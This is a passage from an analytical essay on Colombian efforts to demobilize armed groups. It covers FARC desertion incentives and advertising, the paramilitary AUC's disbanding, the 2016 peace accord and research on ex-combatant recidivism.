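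The interview also served as a military debriefing. A typical report was 20 to 40 pages long, mostly information the army could use against the FARC. The PAHD paid deserters extra for strategic information and for weapons they brought in. After receiving PAHD benefits for about three months, deserters moved to the civilian side of the program for reintegration.

*Preliminary Results of a Survey of Demobilized Combatants in Colombia* (Arjona and Kalyvas, 2006) reports that the government gave deserters two years of housing, food, clothing and education or training, and subsidized some small businesses. At first, deserters lived in safe houses of about 40 people in residential neighborhoods of big cities. After a bomb exploded in front of one in Bogotá in July 2005, the government closed them all within weeks and moved most of the residents to rural areas.

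Only 13 percent of the deserters whom Arjona and Kalyvas interviewed that summer had work, and most complained of broken promises. About three-quarters of the former guerrillas said they would not return to where they lived when they joined, mainly because they thought it would be dangerous. In terms of the leaving condition, the new life was worth less than the government advertised and the danger was real, but thousands of people still took the offer.

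### The reasons deserters gave

PAHD staff recorded a main reason for leaving in each case. Enzo Nussio and Juan Ugarriza, in *Why Rebels Stop Fighting*, give the breakdown for 19,254 FARC deserters. These were the most common reasons, in percent:

| Recorded reason | Held some command | Rank and file | All deserters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistreatment by the group | 25.8 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| Wanting a different life | 27.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
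| Military pressure | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Missing family | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Disagreement with the group | 9.6 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

Arjona and Kalyvas asked FARC deserters a similar question and got very different answers. Fifty-five percent said they wanted to be with their families again, and 38 percent said they were tired of life as a combatant. Only 2 percent wanted to earn money, and only 2 percent thought the group was close to losing. The survey's full set of percentages adds up to more than 100, so people could evidently give more than one reason. PAHD analysts had to fit each deserter's story under one of 23 headings. They might have counted a man who wanted to go home and raise his children as wanting a different life, so the ministry's 7 percent for family is probably much too low.

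Few deserters had just one reason. Rosenau and colleagues found 535 interviews with children who had demobilized and read eight of them closely. A boy they call Alejandro deserted the ELN, Colombia's second-largest guerrilla group, because it treated him badly. Two weeks later his old commander came looking for him, so he joined the FARC, where two of his brothers were serving. He went hungry there and deserted again within months, aged 13. It is hard to say whether hunger, abuse or fear of the ELN explains his final escape.

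### Desertion rose as the FARC declined

A guerrilla may have an ordinary grievance, such as missing his mother, for years without deserting. To explain why fighters left when they did, Nussio and Ugarriza argue that an armed group keeps its members by giving them food and protection, keeping them committed to a cause, and punishing those who try to leave. When the group starts losing battles or money, it can do less of this, and its members think more about their own lives.

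Nussio and Ugarriza tested this with the records of 19,504 FARC members who had received certification and were not under arrest. The military part of the test used seven shocks that nearly every guerrilla would have heard about. Five were killings of top commanders between 2007 and 2011. The other two were army rescues of well-known hostages, including the 2008 operation that freed the politician Ingrid Betancourt. They split Colombia's departments, or provinces, into two groups by how often the FARC and the army had clashed there before 2002, then compared how desertion changed in each group in the three months after each shock. They counted each deserter where he had operated, because many traveled far to surrender. For example, 2,750 surrendered in Bogotá, where the FARC had almost no armed presence.

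A traditional FARC department normally lost a few members a month, and the average across all departments was 3.1. Killing a commander added about 2.2 desertions in FARC departments relative to the others, and rescuing a hostage added about 3.8. These estimates fell to 1.0 and 2.6 after accounting for earlier desertions, which matter because one fighter's escape can encourage others.

The financial analysis used two prices that the FARC could hardly control: the peso-dollar exchange rate and the American price of cocaine. Traffickers sell cocaine for dollars, so a stronger peso leaves everyone in the Colombian coca business with less local money. When the dollar lost 1,000 pesos in value, desertion rose by about 2.4 people a month in a FARC department. A one-dollar drop in the American price of a gram of cocaine was associated with about 1.3 more deserters a year per department, where the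 average was 31.

Nussio and Ugarriza also read military reports on about 840 deserters to see how the group's decline affected individual fighters. The killing of the commander known as Mono Jojoy in 2010 disrupted supplies, and one deserter recalled that from then on "every structure had to find its own supplies". Other deserters concluded that the FARC would never take power, which made their sacrifices seem pointless. A man who had served for 18 years said he was fighting for nothing. The evidence about money was less clear, although several deserters said the government's destruction of coca crops had left their units short of it.

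According to the reports, commanders became stricter when the army was near and executed more people for trying to leave. Some members fled as a result, afraid that their own side would kill them over an old offense or a rumor. The reports did not support the idea that a declining group loses control of its members.

The study covers only seven shocks, and four of them fell within ten months in 2007 and 2008, when almost everything was going badly for the FARC. The model controls for the number of military operations in each department, but it may not account for everything that made those months unusual. Even so, the study is the best evidence available on the timing of desertions. It also helps explain why so few deserters named military pressure as their reason. A fighter whose food stopped arriving after an air strike might truthfully tell his interviewer that he wanted a different life.

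Oppenheim and colleagues found that guerrillas who felt more besieged were no more likely to demobilize, which seems to contradict this. But they compared deserters with fighters the army had captured, who had usually felt plenty of pressure too, so any effect of pressure would have been hard to detect. Nussio and Ugarriza compared the same departments over time, which suits the question better.

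### Going home or joining the other side

A guerrilla who wanted to leave could also join the paramilitaries, right-wing militias that fought the FARC, paid salaries and let their men loot. Oppenheim and colleagues studied who demobilized and who switched sides, using a survey that a Colombian research group conducted in early 2008. Their sample had 506 guerrillas who had demobilized individually, 27 who had joined the paramilitaries, and 49 whom the army had captured. They used the captured guerrillas as a proxy for those who had stayed.

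Guerrillas' motives for joining predicted whether they would switch sides to the paramilitaries. In a comparison of side-switchers with captives, those who had joined out of ideological belief were almost 85 percent less likely to have switched than those who had joined for other reasons, and those who had joined out of economic need were 3.8 times as likely. Neither motive predicted individual demobilization. The paramilitaries seem to have attracted people who needed an income, while the government's offer attracted believers and the poor about equally.

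Oppenheim and colleagues also report that ideological recruits were much more likely to leave if their unit took goods from peasants by force, and that economic recruits were less likely to. This is plausible, but the statistical evidence is thin. A believer who joined to defend peasants has a reason to feel betrayed when his unit robs them, while someone who joined for money may not mind. But about 14 percent of the sample had joined for ideology and 6.5 percent reported such robbery, so if the two were unrelated, only about five of the 582 people would have been in both groups. The model estimates that the combination made demobilization about 41,000 times as likely relative to capture, and an estimate that large usually means the groups are too small to measure anything precisely.

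Other records offer some support for the idea. Deserters with some command authority were more than twice as likely as ordinary fighters to cite disagreement with the group. Rosenau and colleagues found that former university students often complained that the FARC had abandoned its revolutionary principles, although only 34 of the 12,126 former FARC members in the database had been university students.

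### The people no interviewer could reach

All this evidence comes from people who survived and reported to the authorities. It leaves out guerrillas who died trying to escape, those who went home quietly, and those who never wanted to leave. Deserters also had to satisfy military interviewers who had been their enemies days before. They needed to say enough to prove they had been guerrillas without confessing to serious crimes, and they had little reason to praise the FARC.

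Arjona and Kalyvas interviewed 829 former fighters in 2005 and checked whether deserters give a biased picture of ordinary members. Of these fighters, 439 had deserted individually from the guerrillas or the paramilitaries, and 390 were paramilitaries whose commanders had disbanded the whole unit. Those 390 had not chosen to desert, so their answers could show what ordinary members were like. Their answers were mostly similar to those of the paramilitary deserters, which led Arjona and Kalyvas to suggest that interviewing deserters may introduce less bias than researchers had thought.

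That is more encouraging for the paramilitaries than for the FARC. Most paramilitary groups let members take leave and even resign. The FARC rarely let anyone go, so its deserters may have differed more from those who stayed. In the survey, 57 percent of FARC deserters had tried to leave at least once before, but the survey could not include people who were killed on their first attempt.

The captives in Oppenheim and colleagues' study are an imperfect substitute for the missing loyalists. The survey sampled people who had passed through the reintegration program, which admitted arrested guerrillas only if they had committed no crime beyond belonging to the group. Captured fighters with worse records were therefore probably left out. In the same survey, 155 of 476 FARC deserters said fear of leaving had kept them in the group, the most common reason given. Some of the guerrillas who stayed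 until the end may have wanted to leave as much as the deserters did.

### Advertising to guerrillas

Few guerrillas took up the offer at first, so the defense ministry began to advertise it. *Peacefully Demobilizing Rebels* (Aparicio, Jetter and Parsons, 2023) dates the first football message to a national team match against Paraguay on January 15, 2005. The ministry chose football because guerrillas followed the team too, and it spent up to 90 percent of the campaign's budget on airtime during matches. The early messages were about family, such as "If you are going to support someone, let it be your team: your family!" In 2010 the advertising agency, Lowe/SSP3, switched to cheerful appeals to national unity, such as one in which a soldier saves a seat for a guerrilla so that they can watch the game together.

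The agency also ran Christmas campaigns. In one, it floated balls down rivers toward the rebels, and in another it used beams of light rising from villages to show them the way home. In 2013 it collected childhood photographs from the mothers of 27 guerrillas and printed them with the line "Before you were a guerrilla, you were my son." The creative director, Jose Miguel Sokoloff, told PRI (2013) that he hoped to convince rebels that "demobilization is a real and safe option".

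The Bogotá Post reports that 208 guerrillas demobilized during the holiday season of the light beams and 218 after the mothers' campaign, which it calls a triumph. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many would have demobilized anyway. Between 2003 and 2016, an average of 3.25 FARC members demobilized each day, or about 200 every two months. If the holiday season lasted two months, 208 was about average. Nussio and Ugarriza tested the Christmas campaigns of 2010, 2011 and 2012 and found no link with the number of desertions.

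*Guerrilla Marketing*, by the anthropologist Alexander Fattal, criticizes the campaigns more fundamentally. Fattal did fieldwork with the defense ministry, former rebels, political exiles in Sweden and peace negotiators in Havana. He argues that the government was trying to turn Marxist guerrillas into consumer citizens, and that marketing and militarism had converged. The FARC made a similar complaint and regarded the program as a weapon against it. The defense ministry's own goals suggest that the FARC was right, though a program can weaken an armed group and still help the people who leave it.

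Advertising can also promise more than a program delivers. At one event attended by the defense minister, well-known artists and journalists, officials presented Ciro, a former FARC fighter who had started a business, as evidence that reintegration worked. Months later, Ciro said that officials had kept none of the promises they made that night and that he was losing money every month. Former fighters who could reassure their old comrades that surrender was safe could also tell them stories like his.

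The family message may also have suited some guerrillas better than others. More than a fifth of the FARC's deserters were women. In the William J. Perry Center's *Recap* of a forum on FARC demobilization, a speaker who had interviewed female deserters said some had joined for a sense of power and belonging, or to be near loved ones who were already members. She thought appeals to women should address these motives. A poster about going home to her mother might remind such a woman of what she had wanted to escape.

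### The offer and the offensive

Aparicio and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of persuasion from that of military pressure. They had daily demobilization figures for all 1,122 Colombian municipalities from 2003 to 2016. They used the national team's football matches as a natural experiment, since the army did not decide when they were played. In the years when matches carried messages, about 11 more rebels than usual demobilized nationwide on the day after a match. There was no such increase in 2003 and 2004, when matches carried no messages.

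Two further checks made it more likely that the messages were responsible. The effect was 27 percent larger after matches played around dusk, when guerrillas had more free time. Rain weakens radio and television signals, and fewer people demobilized where it had rained during a dusk match. Rain at dusk on days without a match did not reduce demobilization, so rain was probably not just making it harder to walk out.

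The national-unity messages had almost no effect. The family messages worked when the team lost a match it had been expected to win, after which 35 people demobilized in a day. Aparicio and colleagues think sad guerrillas are more receptive to reminders of home. They found a similar pattern without any messages. Demobilizations rose after family holidays such as Mother's Day, but only where the weather was unusually cold.

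They credit the family messages with more than 1,000 demobilizations, roughly 6 percent of the total over the period. That is a good result for an advertising campaign, though most deserters must have had other reasons. The Christmas light-beam campaign also told guerrillas that their families were waiting, so its null result is hard to reconcile with this finding. But Nussio and Ugarriza counted desertions by month, so they could have missed a rise that lasted only a day or two.

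Recorded desertions spiked within a day or two of a match, even though Nussio and Ugarriza say that deserters usually entered the ministry's system between a few days and two weeks after leaving. A guerrilla deep in the jungle could hardly hear a message in the evening and register the next day. The messages may have worked mainly on people who were already near a town, such as militia members, or who had left the group and were hesitating to surrender.

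Most deserters had heard about the program, mainly by radio, but they rarely mentioned it as a reason for leaving, and some denied that it had been decisive. Commanders had told many of them that the army would extract their information and then kill them. A message that helped a fighter stop believing this could have influenced his decision even if he never thought of it as a reason.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the offer itself. Aparicio and colleagues measured what happened when the government advertised the offer, which was in force whether or not there was a match that day. Nussio and Ugarriza point out that its terms changed little between 2002 and 2017, so they had no period without it to compare. Earlier years don't help much, because the expanded program arrived in the same year as Uribe's offensive, and the FARC had been growing before then, which would have kept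 desertion low anyway.

The government's records include only deserters who registered. Without the program, some of them would have left for another city without being counted, and others would have stayed in the FARC because they had nowhere safe to go. The program may have encouraged desertion or brought in existing deserters to be counted and questioned, and the available data don't show how much it did of each.

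Each policy probably depended on the other to work. The offensive made life in the FARC worse and victory less believable, and the offer gave people who wanted to leave an alternative to prison. This is a judgment, since no one has measured what either policy would have achieved alone.

### What the FARC lost

FARC membership fell from about 21,000 in 2002 to fewer than 9,000 in 2008, the year desertion peaked. Deaths and arrests also contributed, and new recruits replaced some of the losses, so the net decline doesn't show how much desertion mattered. Many of the 19,504 people who left were also not jungle fighters; about 6,000 said they had belonged to the militias.

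Around 12 percent of the deserters had held some level of command. This is a larger share than Chieu Hoi seems to have attracted, although the two programs defined rank differently. In 2007 the army killed Negro Acacio, who ran the FARC's 16th Front, and 13 members of his inner circle then deserted, including two midlevel commanders. Deserters like these knew the supply routes and the habits of other leaders.

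Deserters' information helped the army cause further losses. They provided some of the intelligence behind the killing of Mono Jojoy and the 2010 hostage rescue, two of the shocks that Nussio and Ugarriza link to more desertion. Aparicio and colleagues note that many consider the demobilizations the main reason for the FARC's decline, while Nussio and Ugarriza emphasize how decline increased desertion. Desertion and decline probably reinforced each other, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed to the other.

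After 2008, the FARC adapted by returning to small-scale guerrilla tactics and avoiding direct battles. It also brought in people from its urban networks and young people from the areas it influenced. Its numbers then held fairly steady for several years even though members kept deserting. More than a quarter of deserters had been in the group for less than a year, so the program was partly removing recent recruits whom the FARC could replace. Longer-serving members complained that the newcomers lacked conviction.

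Nussio and Ugarriza found preliminary evidence that desertion was associated with the forced recruitment of minors, and they warn that a successful desertion program may have led the FARC to take more children to replace deserters. Of the deserters in their data, 2,801 were under 18 when they left. A government that encourages desertion without protecting the villages where the group recruits may just shift the harm to other families.

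The FARC and the government began peace negotiations in 2012. Members could now hope for a better deal by staying, since an agreement might let them leave the war with their comrades and without betraying them. Desertions leveled off but continued in sizable numbers.

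## What happened when whole Colombian armed groups demobilized?

About 19,000 people deserted the FARC over 15 years. Colombia's paramilitaries demobilized some 32,000 people in about three years, because their commanders had agreed to disband. The FARC's leaders signed their own agreement in 2016, and about 14,000 members gave up their weapons the next year. Such agreements are difficult mainly because they require the consent of commanders, who usually have the worst crimes to answer for.

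### Terms for the paramilitaries

The United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia (AUC) was the paramilitaries' umbrella organization. Jonsson (2015), in *Aiding the End of Conflict?*, describes it as a mix of private militias, drug cartels and genuine rural self-defense groups, which spent the 1990s mainly attacking civilians it suspected of supporting the FARC. The AUC declared a ceasefire in December 2002 and promised President Uribe's government in July 2003 that it would disband. Its first bloc demobilized in Medellín in November 2003 and its last units in August 2006.

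Ordinary members got a pardon. Congress had changed the amnesty law in 2002 so that the government could use it for groups it did not recognize as political. A paramilitary with no serious charges against him could be pardoned for belonging to the group, having illegal weapons and related offenses, usually without confessing to much else.

The government's first proposal for commanders, in 2003, would have let them avoid prison. After an outcry in Colombia and abroad, Congress passed the stricter Justice and Peace Law in 2005, which also covered guerrilla deserters. Under this law, a judge set the ordinary sentence for a man's crimes, which could run to decades, and then replaced it with one of five to eight years. In return, according to VICE News' *How do you turn 57000 former militants into model citizens*, he had to admit his crimes, take part in truth-telling sessions, compensate his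 victims and promise not to go back to crime.

Several commanders also faced cocaine charges in the United States. Uribe suspended their extradition for as long as they kept to the deal, but no law obliged him to, so the promise that probably mattered most to them depended on his continued goodwill.

Violence against civilians fell after the AUC disbanded, according to Jonsson. The army was also driving the FARC away from the cities in those years, so the demobilization can't account for the whole decline.

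### Staged demobilizations

Demobilized paramilitaries received a monthly stipend, and a commander who arrived with a large force looked cooperative, so there were two reasons to pad the list of fighters. A commander could also send outsiders to the ceremony in place of some of his real fighters and keep those fighters for later.

The best evidence that outsiders posed as fighters comes from the AUC's Northern Bloc, where nearly 4,800 people demobilized in March 2006. That month, investigators seized a computer from one of the bloc's midlevel commanders, known as Don Antonio. It contained instructions to recruit unemployed peasants to pose as paramilitaries and to coach them on what to tell prosecutors. In Medellín, the government's peace commissioner, Luis Carlos Restrepo, said that commanders had slipped street criminals in among the fighters 48 hours before the ceremony. Prosecutors later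 charged Restrepo over the 2006 surrender of a supposed FARC company. Many of its several dozen members had apparently never been guerrillas. Restrepo denied wrongdoing and left the country.

The overall numbers also look odd. The AUC handed over about 18,000 weapons for 32,000 people, and most estimates from the start of the talks had put its strength below 20,000. These gaps may reflect impostors, but they don't prove much, because a militia also has drivers, cooks, lookouts and tax collectors who may never carry a rifle. Nobody has a reliable count of the impostors. Including them makes the program's recidivism rate look better than it was, because a peasant who posed as a fighter for a day has no armed group to return to.

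### The groups that followed

Almost half of the AUC's former factions took up arms again, and some became the core of criminal organizations that still operate, according to Vásquez-Cortés (2024) in *Peer Effects and Recidivism*. The most powerful of them is the Clan del Golfo, which now calls itself the Gaitanista Army. Its founder, Daniel Rendón, was a paramilitary whose brother had commanded one of the AUC's blocs and disbanded it under the agreement.

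Daly's *Organized Violence after Civil War* followed 37 Colombian militias and traced the differences in which ones rearmed mainly to where they had recruited. Members of militias that had recruited locally still lived near one another after demobilizing, while members brought in from elsewhere went home and dispersed. When two neighboring groups differed in this way, one kept its strength as the other dissolved, and the shift in the balance of power made renewed fighting more likely. A government could in principle anticipate this risk by asking each unit where its members were from.

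### What courts and the president changed

Nearly all the paramilitaries had disbanded by May 2006, when the Constitutional Court ruled on the Justice and Peace Law. The court kept the five-to-eight-year sentences but set stricter conditions for receiving them. A commander who hid a crime could now lose his reduced sentence. Commanders could no longer count time in the negotiation zone toward their sentences, and they had to compensate victims from their legal property as well as their illegal gains.

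In July 2007, the Supreme Court ruled that ordinary fighters could not be pardoned for joining a paramilitary group. Colombian law allows pardons only for political crimes, and the court held that joining was not one because the paramilitaries had not been trying to overthrow the state. About 19,000 people had disarmed in exchange for pardons that were still pending, which the state could no longer grant. Congress tried to fix this in 2009, but the Constitutional Court struck down the attempt. A law passed at the end of 2010 let the fighters stay out of prison if they gave an account of their group and committed no new crimes.

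*Building Citizens* (Carranza Franco 2016) argues that the original policy was aimed at drug lords and guerrilla deserters and neglected the future of the rank and file, and that the courts' corrections then left former fighters in legal and institutional uncertainty. The courts had sound reasons for each ruling, but in 2008 a 22-year-old ex-paramilitary who had kept his side of the bargain could still face prison.

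The largest change came on May 13, 2008, when Uribe extradited 14 paramilitary leaders to the United States. He said that they had kept committing crimes from prison and had failed to compensate their victims, which would have released him from his promise not to extradite them. Many victims were still dismayed, because American courts would try the men for cocaine trafficking rather than massacres, and the men could do much less to help find the dead from a prison in the United States. Critics also noted that some of the leaders had begun to describe their dealings with Colombian politicians, including allies of the president. Both accounts may be true. Diego Murillo, known as Don Berna, had expected to serve no more than eight years, but a judge in New York sentenced him to 31.

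The law worked slowly but roughly as written for the commanders who stayed. The first sentence to survive appeal came in 2010. Six commanders left prison in the months after the end of 2013, and VICE News reported that nearly 200 more former paramilitaries were eligible for release.

### Terms for the FARC

Intelligence analysts and former guerrillas told Jonsson and a colleague that mass desertion did much to bring the FARC to peace talks in 2012, though Jonsson notes that this is hard to verify. The FARC's negotiators had seen what happened to the AUC, and their 2016 agreement legally guaranteed several things the paramilitaries had taken on trust.

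| | AUC, 2003–2006 | FARC, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| People demobilized | about 32,000 | about 14,000 |
| Ordinary members | Pardon for membership and related offenses | Amnesty for rebellion and related offenses |
| Grave crimes, full confession | Five to eight years in prison | Five to eight years of restricted liberty outside prison |
| Grave crimes, no confession | Ordinary courts and sentences | Up to 20 years in prison |
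| Extradition | Suspended at the president's discretion | Barred for acts before the accord |
| Politics | No role in the agreement | A legal party with guaranteed seats in Congress until 2026 |

The amnesty law of December 2016 covered rebellion and related crimes, such as carrying weapons. It excluded crimes against humanity, serious war crimes, hostage-taking, torture, rape and the recruitment of children. Those cases go to the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court created by the accord, which also tries soldiers. Defendants who tell the whole truth early serve their sentences outside prison, with limits on where they may live and travel, and do work meant to repair some of the harm. Those who confess late go to prison for five to eight years.

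The accord also tried to keep the FARC's members together. *Headway and Hurdles* (Olaya, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that the accord deliberately avoided the usual model of individual reintegration. Former guerrillas gathered in rural camps, handed their weapons to UN monitors and could pool their grants in cooperatives. Each got a monthly stipend worth 90 percent of the minimum wage, now about $325, and a one-time payment of about $2,000 toward a business.

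Voters narrowly rejected the first version of the agreement in October 2016. The two sides revised it within weeks, and Congress approved the new text without a second referendum. This gave the agreement's opponents a lasting grievance. Sur's *¿Quo Vadis Colombia?* cites the hard right's slogan of tearing the agreement to shreds.

### Those who refused and those who returned

Some guerrillas never accepted the accord. The FARC's 1st Front, in the southeastern jungle, announced in mid-2016 that it would not disarm, and its commander, known as Iván Mordisco, later led one of the largest dissident forces.

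Others signed the accord and later abandoned it. In April 2018 the authorities arrested Jesús Santrich, one of the FARC's negotiators, because American prosecutors wanted him for a cocaine deal he had allegedly made after the accord. He said it was a setup. The special court refused to extradite him because it found too little evidence of when the alleged crime took place, and he disappeared soon after his release. In August 2019 he appeared in a video in which Iván Márquez, who had led the FARC's negotiating team, announced a return to war. Around 20 former senior and midlevel commanders joined them in a group they called the Second Marquetalia.

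Márquez said that the state had betrayed the accord. His complaint is weak in Santrich's case, since the accord protected nobody from charges over new crimes, and the court built to protect Santrich had done so. Other parts of the complaint are stronger. The Constitutional Court decided in 2017 that civilians who had financed or helped armed groups did not have to appear before the special court, so fewer of the FARC's old enemies would have to answer there. President Iván Duque, whose party had campaigned against the accord, tried in 2019 to rewrite parts of the law governing that court, but Congress and the judges stopped him. The promised land reform has hardly begun. Olaya and colleagues cite a Kroc Institute count which found that, after eight years, there had been only minimal progress on 70 percent of the rural reform commitments.

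The state honored the parts of its peace agreement with the FARC that protected individuals better than the parts meant to change the countryside. The amnesties remained in force, former members received their stipends, and the ban on extradition held in its first serious test. That may be why most former members did not follow the FARC's chief negotiator when he led a return to war.

### The dispute over punishment

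Colombian human rights lawyers challenged the Justice and Peace Law in the Constitutional Court because they thought eight years in prison for dozens of murders was close to impunity, and that the law as written required perpetrators to reveal very little of the truth in exchange. Ten years later, opponents of the FARC accord made the same objection more loudly, when the guerrillas' leaders would not go to prison at all. The UN's refusal to endorse amnesties for war crimes ruled out the simplest solution.

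Government negotiators replied that no leader who could still fight would sign an agreement that sent him to prison for many years. The FARC had said throughout the talks that its leaders would not go to jail. The leaving condition from the first section leads to the same conclusion. Staying has a fairly high value for a commander with thousands of armed men and a border he can cross, and a 30-year sentence makes the value of leaving negative even if he fully believes the promise.

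The AUC's record complicates this argument, since its leaders eventually accepted prison terms. But when they agreed to disband in 2003, the government was proposing no prison, and by the time it toughened the terms, many of their units had disbanded. They also risked prison in the United States if they backed out. The least a commander will accept therefore depends on what else could happen to him. The FARC's leaders had lost ground for a decade, but no one could dictate terms to them, so they held out for better ones.

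Victims wanted more than punishment. Under the 2005 law, paramilitaries confessed to tens of thousands of crimes and led investigators to thousands of bodies, and their testimony helped convict dozens of members of Congress. Ordinary trials had produced nothing comparable. The Special Jurisdiction for Peace issued its first sentences in September 2025, almost nine years after the accord. Seven former members of the FARC's top command received the maximum of eight years' restricted liberty for a kidnapping policy with more than 21,000 victims. Some former hostages understandably thought this far too light. But the sentences depended on the seven accepting responsibility, and it is hard to see why they would have done so if confessing had meant prison.

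### How many went back to crime?

Recidivism is difficult to measure because criminals who aren't caught don't appear in police records. In 2013 and 2014, Sarah Zukerman Daly, Laura Paler and Cyrus Samii surveyed a random sample of 1,158 former paramilitaries and guerrillas, in and out of prison, in 47 municipalities. They also had confidential data from prosecutors. That data alone suggested that 11 percent of ex-combatants had gone back to crime, and adding the survey raised the estimate to 24 percent (Good Authority, 2016).

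The researchers got people to admit to crimes partly by letting them answer the sensitive questions privately. They also used list experiments, in which respondents hear a list of activities and say only how many they have done. Some respondents hear the same list with a crime added. The difference between the two groups' averages shows roughly how common that crime is without revealing who committed it.

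Here are the main estimates. They use different definitions and cover different years, so the differences between them don't show a trend.

| Source | People covered | Measure | Share reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors' data in Good Authority | Former paramilitaries and guerrillas | Criminal records | 11% |
| Survey in Good Authority | 1,158 former paramilitaries and guerrillas | Criminal records plus admissions | 24% |
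| Vásquez-Cortés | More than 16,000 former paramilitaries | Arrests | about 15% |
| Colombia's reintegration agency | About 60,000 registered ex-combatants | Agency records | 20% |

The agency's figure comes from Colombia Reports' *Education key to keep Colombia’s ex-combatants on the straight and narrow* (2016). All four cover people who demobilized before the 2016 accord, and most group former AUC members with individual deserters.

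Most of the former fighters surveyed had neither clearly returned to crime nor fully reintegrated. In *Retorno a la legalidad o reincidencia de excombatientes en Colombia* (2014), Fundación Ideas para la Paz, the Bogotá think tank that ran the same survey with the three researchers, classes only 20 percent of respondents as fully reintegrated, meaning that they showed no warning sign at all. Another 56 percent had no confirmed relapse but some sign of risk, such as sympathy for crime or an approach from a recruiter. Criminal groups had approached 46 percent of respondents, and 10 percent had been tempted. The foundation concludes that the process had gone better than its critics claimed, which seems fair given that three-quarters of respondents showed no confirmed return to crime after years in groups that lived by violence.

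In *The Reintegration of Ex-Combatants and Post-Conflict Violence*, González Peña and Dorussen (2019) compared crime across Colombian municipalities from 2003 to 2013. They found that the presence of ex-combatants did not systematically raise murders, though it may have raised robberies. Former paramilitaries who stayed outside the reintegration program did increase crime.

### Comrades, commanders and school

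The survey's clearest finding was that former fighters who stayed close to their comrades or commanders were considerably more likely to commit crimes (Daly, Paler and Samii, 2020, *Wartime ties and the social logic of crime*). The paper also reports that economic opportunity did not predict crime. Former comrades passed on skills and contacts, and made crime seem normal.

The causation could also run the other way, since a man who wants to traffic cocaine has good reason to call his old commander. Two comrades may also both turn to crime because both are poor. Vásquez-Cortés addressed much of this problem by studying men who had served in the same unit but now lived in different towns. If illegal gold mining becomes more profitable near only the first man, but arrests rise for both, money in the second man's own town can't explain his arrest. The most likely explanation is his connection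 to the first. Using arrests from 2013 to 2016, Vásquez-Cortés found that arrests did rise for both, mostly for crimes that need several people.

He also found that crime rose among ex-combatants who lived where illegal gold became more profitable. This does not necessarily contradict Daly and colleagues, who studied whether legal work kept people out of crime, while he studied how much crime paid. A former paramilitary with a construction job may still be interested in guarding an illegal mine.

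In *Explaining Recidivism of Ex-combatants in Colombia*, Kaplan and Nussio (2018) reached similar conclusions about jobs, but not about school. They found that the strongest predictors of a return to crime were antisocial personality traits, weak family ties, little schooling and criminal groups nearby. They took 1,485 people from a 2008 survey, checked police records up to June 2012 to see who had been arrested and when, and added 98 interviews (The Society Pages, 2016). About nine in ten ex-combatants left their groups without finishing high school, and a fifth of the sample later finished it. Those with a diploma were 44 percent less likely to commit crimes, according to Colombia Reports. Unemployment made no major difference for former FARC members, and among former paramilitaries it was associated with slightly less crime.

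Fundación Ideas para la Paz found the opposite, that more schooling was associated with more recidivism, but it counted only the schooling people had before they joined an armed group. Someone who finishes high school at 30, with a family and a job, has shown patience and determination, which might keep him out of trouble even if the diploma did nothing. Someone who was well educated before he joined may have been more useful to his group then and to criminals afterwards. The two studies also measured crime differently, and educated offenders may be better at avoiding arrest. The evidence for adult schooling is promising but doesn't prove that it reduces recidivism.

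People who stayed longer in the reintegration program also committed less crime. In the survey team's simulations, keeping people in the program for at least three years reduced crime the most, followed by cutting their ties to former comrades and commanders. Job training on its own and being better off both appeared to increase crime. Reverse causation seems likely here, because people who go back to crime tend to drop out of programs and successful criminals have more money.

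These results raise a concern about the FARC accord, which kept former guerrillas in camps with the people identified as a risk in the studies. Daly and her colleagues recognized the problem before the 2016 vote, but thought that breaking up the networks by force would be impossible and might restart the war. They suggested winning over the commanders so that they would bring their followers into legal life. Jonsson makes a similar case for midlevel commanders, who had lived and fought beside their men and could lead them toward crime or away from it. Most of the FARC's top leaders stayed with the accord, but Márquez's case showed the risk of relying on commanders.

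### Former FARC members nine years on

About 12,000 of the 14,000 people who laid down arms in 2017 were still in the reintegration process in late 2025. The other 2,000 or so include many who died, at least 481 of them killed in attacks by then, and some who left the process for reasons other than recidivism, so their number doesn't measure recidivism. No official or independent count shows how many former FARC members have returned to an armed group, so their rate of return can't be compared with the AUC's.

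Olaya and colleagues surveyed 319 participants between July and October 2025. When asked what could motivate a return to an armed group, 76 percent said nothing would. The most common motive was self-protection, chosen by 12 percent, while only 2 percent chose better pay. Since the agreement, 29 percent had received an invitation to join or rejoin an armed group, and 34 percent had received a threat from one.

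A third of these ex-combatants said they had been better off economically in the FARC, 59 percent named economic hardship as one of their biggest challenges, and 43 percent named the stigma of being an ex-combatant. Even so, 92 percent were at least somewhat satisfied with the process, and poverty did not seem to be a reason for most of them to go back.

The survey probably understates the problem a little. The researchers had hoped for 500 people, but some stayed away because of security fears. Of the 319 who took part, 188 answered in or near two of the old rural camps, although only about one participant in nine still lives in a camp. Invitations were about twice as common among city residents (42 percent) as among rural residents (20 percent), so the national figure could well be higher than 29 percent. People surveyed in government offices may also hesitate to say they would consider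 rejoining a guerrilla army.

The accord's collective approach to reintegration has weakened. Thousands of former guerrillas have left the political party that grew out of the FARC, and many now manage their reintegration alone. Recruiters for the dissident groups have tried to exploit their frustration with the party. But if ties to old comrades and commanders lead to crime, some of this separation may improve public safety.

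### New talks, and what earlier promises cost them

Illegal armed groups have grown in numbers and territory since 2016. President Gustavo Petro, a former guerrilla, took office in 2022 and opened talks with almost all of them at once, a policy he called total peace. Ceasefires reduced attacks on the army for a time. He suspended talks with the ELN in January 2025 after it attacked a rival group and drove tens of thousands of people from their homes near the Venezuelan border. By February 2026, Olaya and colleagues counted eight separate local conflicts. They reported that the government had suspended ceasefires and that attacks on its forces were rising again.

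Talks with the Clan del Golfo began in Qatar in September 2025. Twenty years after the AUC disbanded, the state was bargaining with successors of some of its members, and Congress had again not yet settled what legal terms to offer. Petro could not stand for reelection, so the president who took office in August 2026 would decide whether to keep anything he had signed. The Clan's commanders could see that the AUC's terms had changed in 2006, 2007 and 2008, after the group disarmed. The FARC's experience is more encouraging, but its protections rested on a constitutional amendment and a dedicated court, which a criminal organization is unlikely to get.

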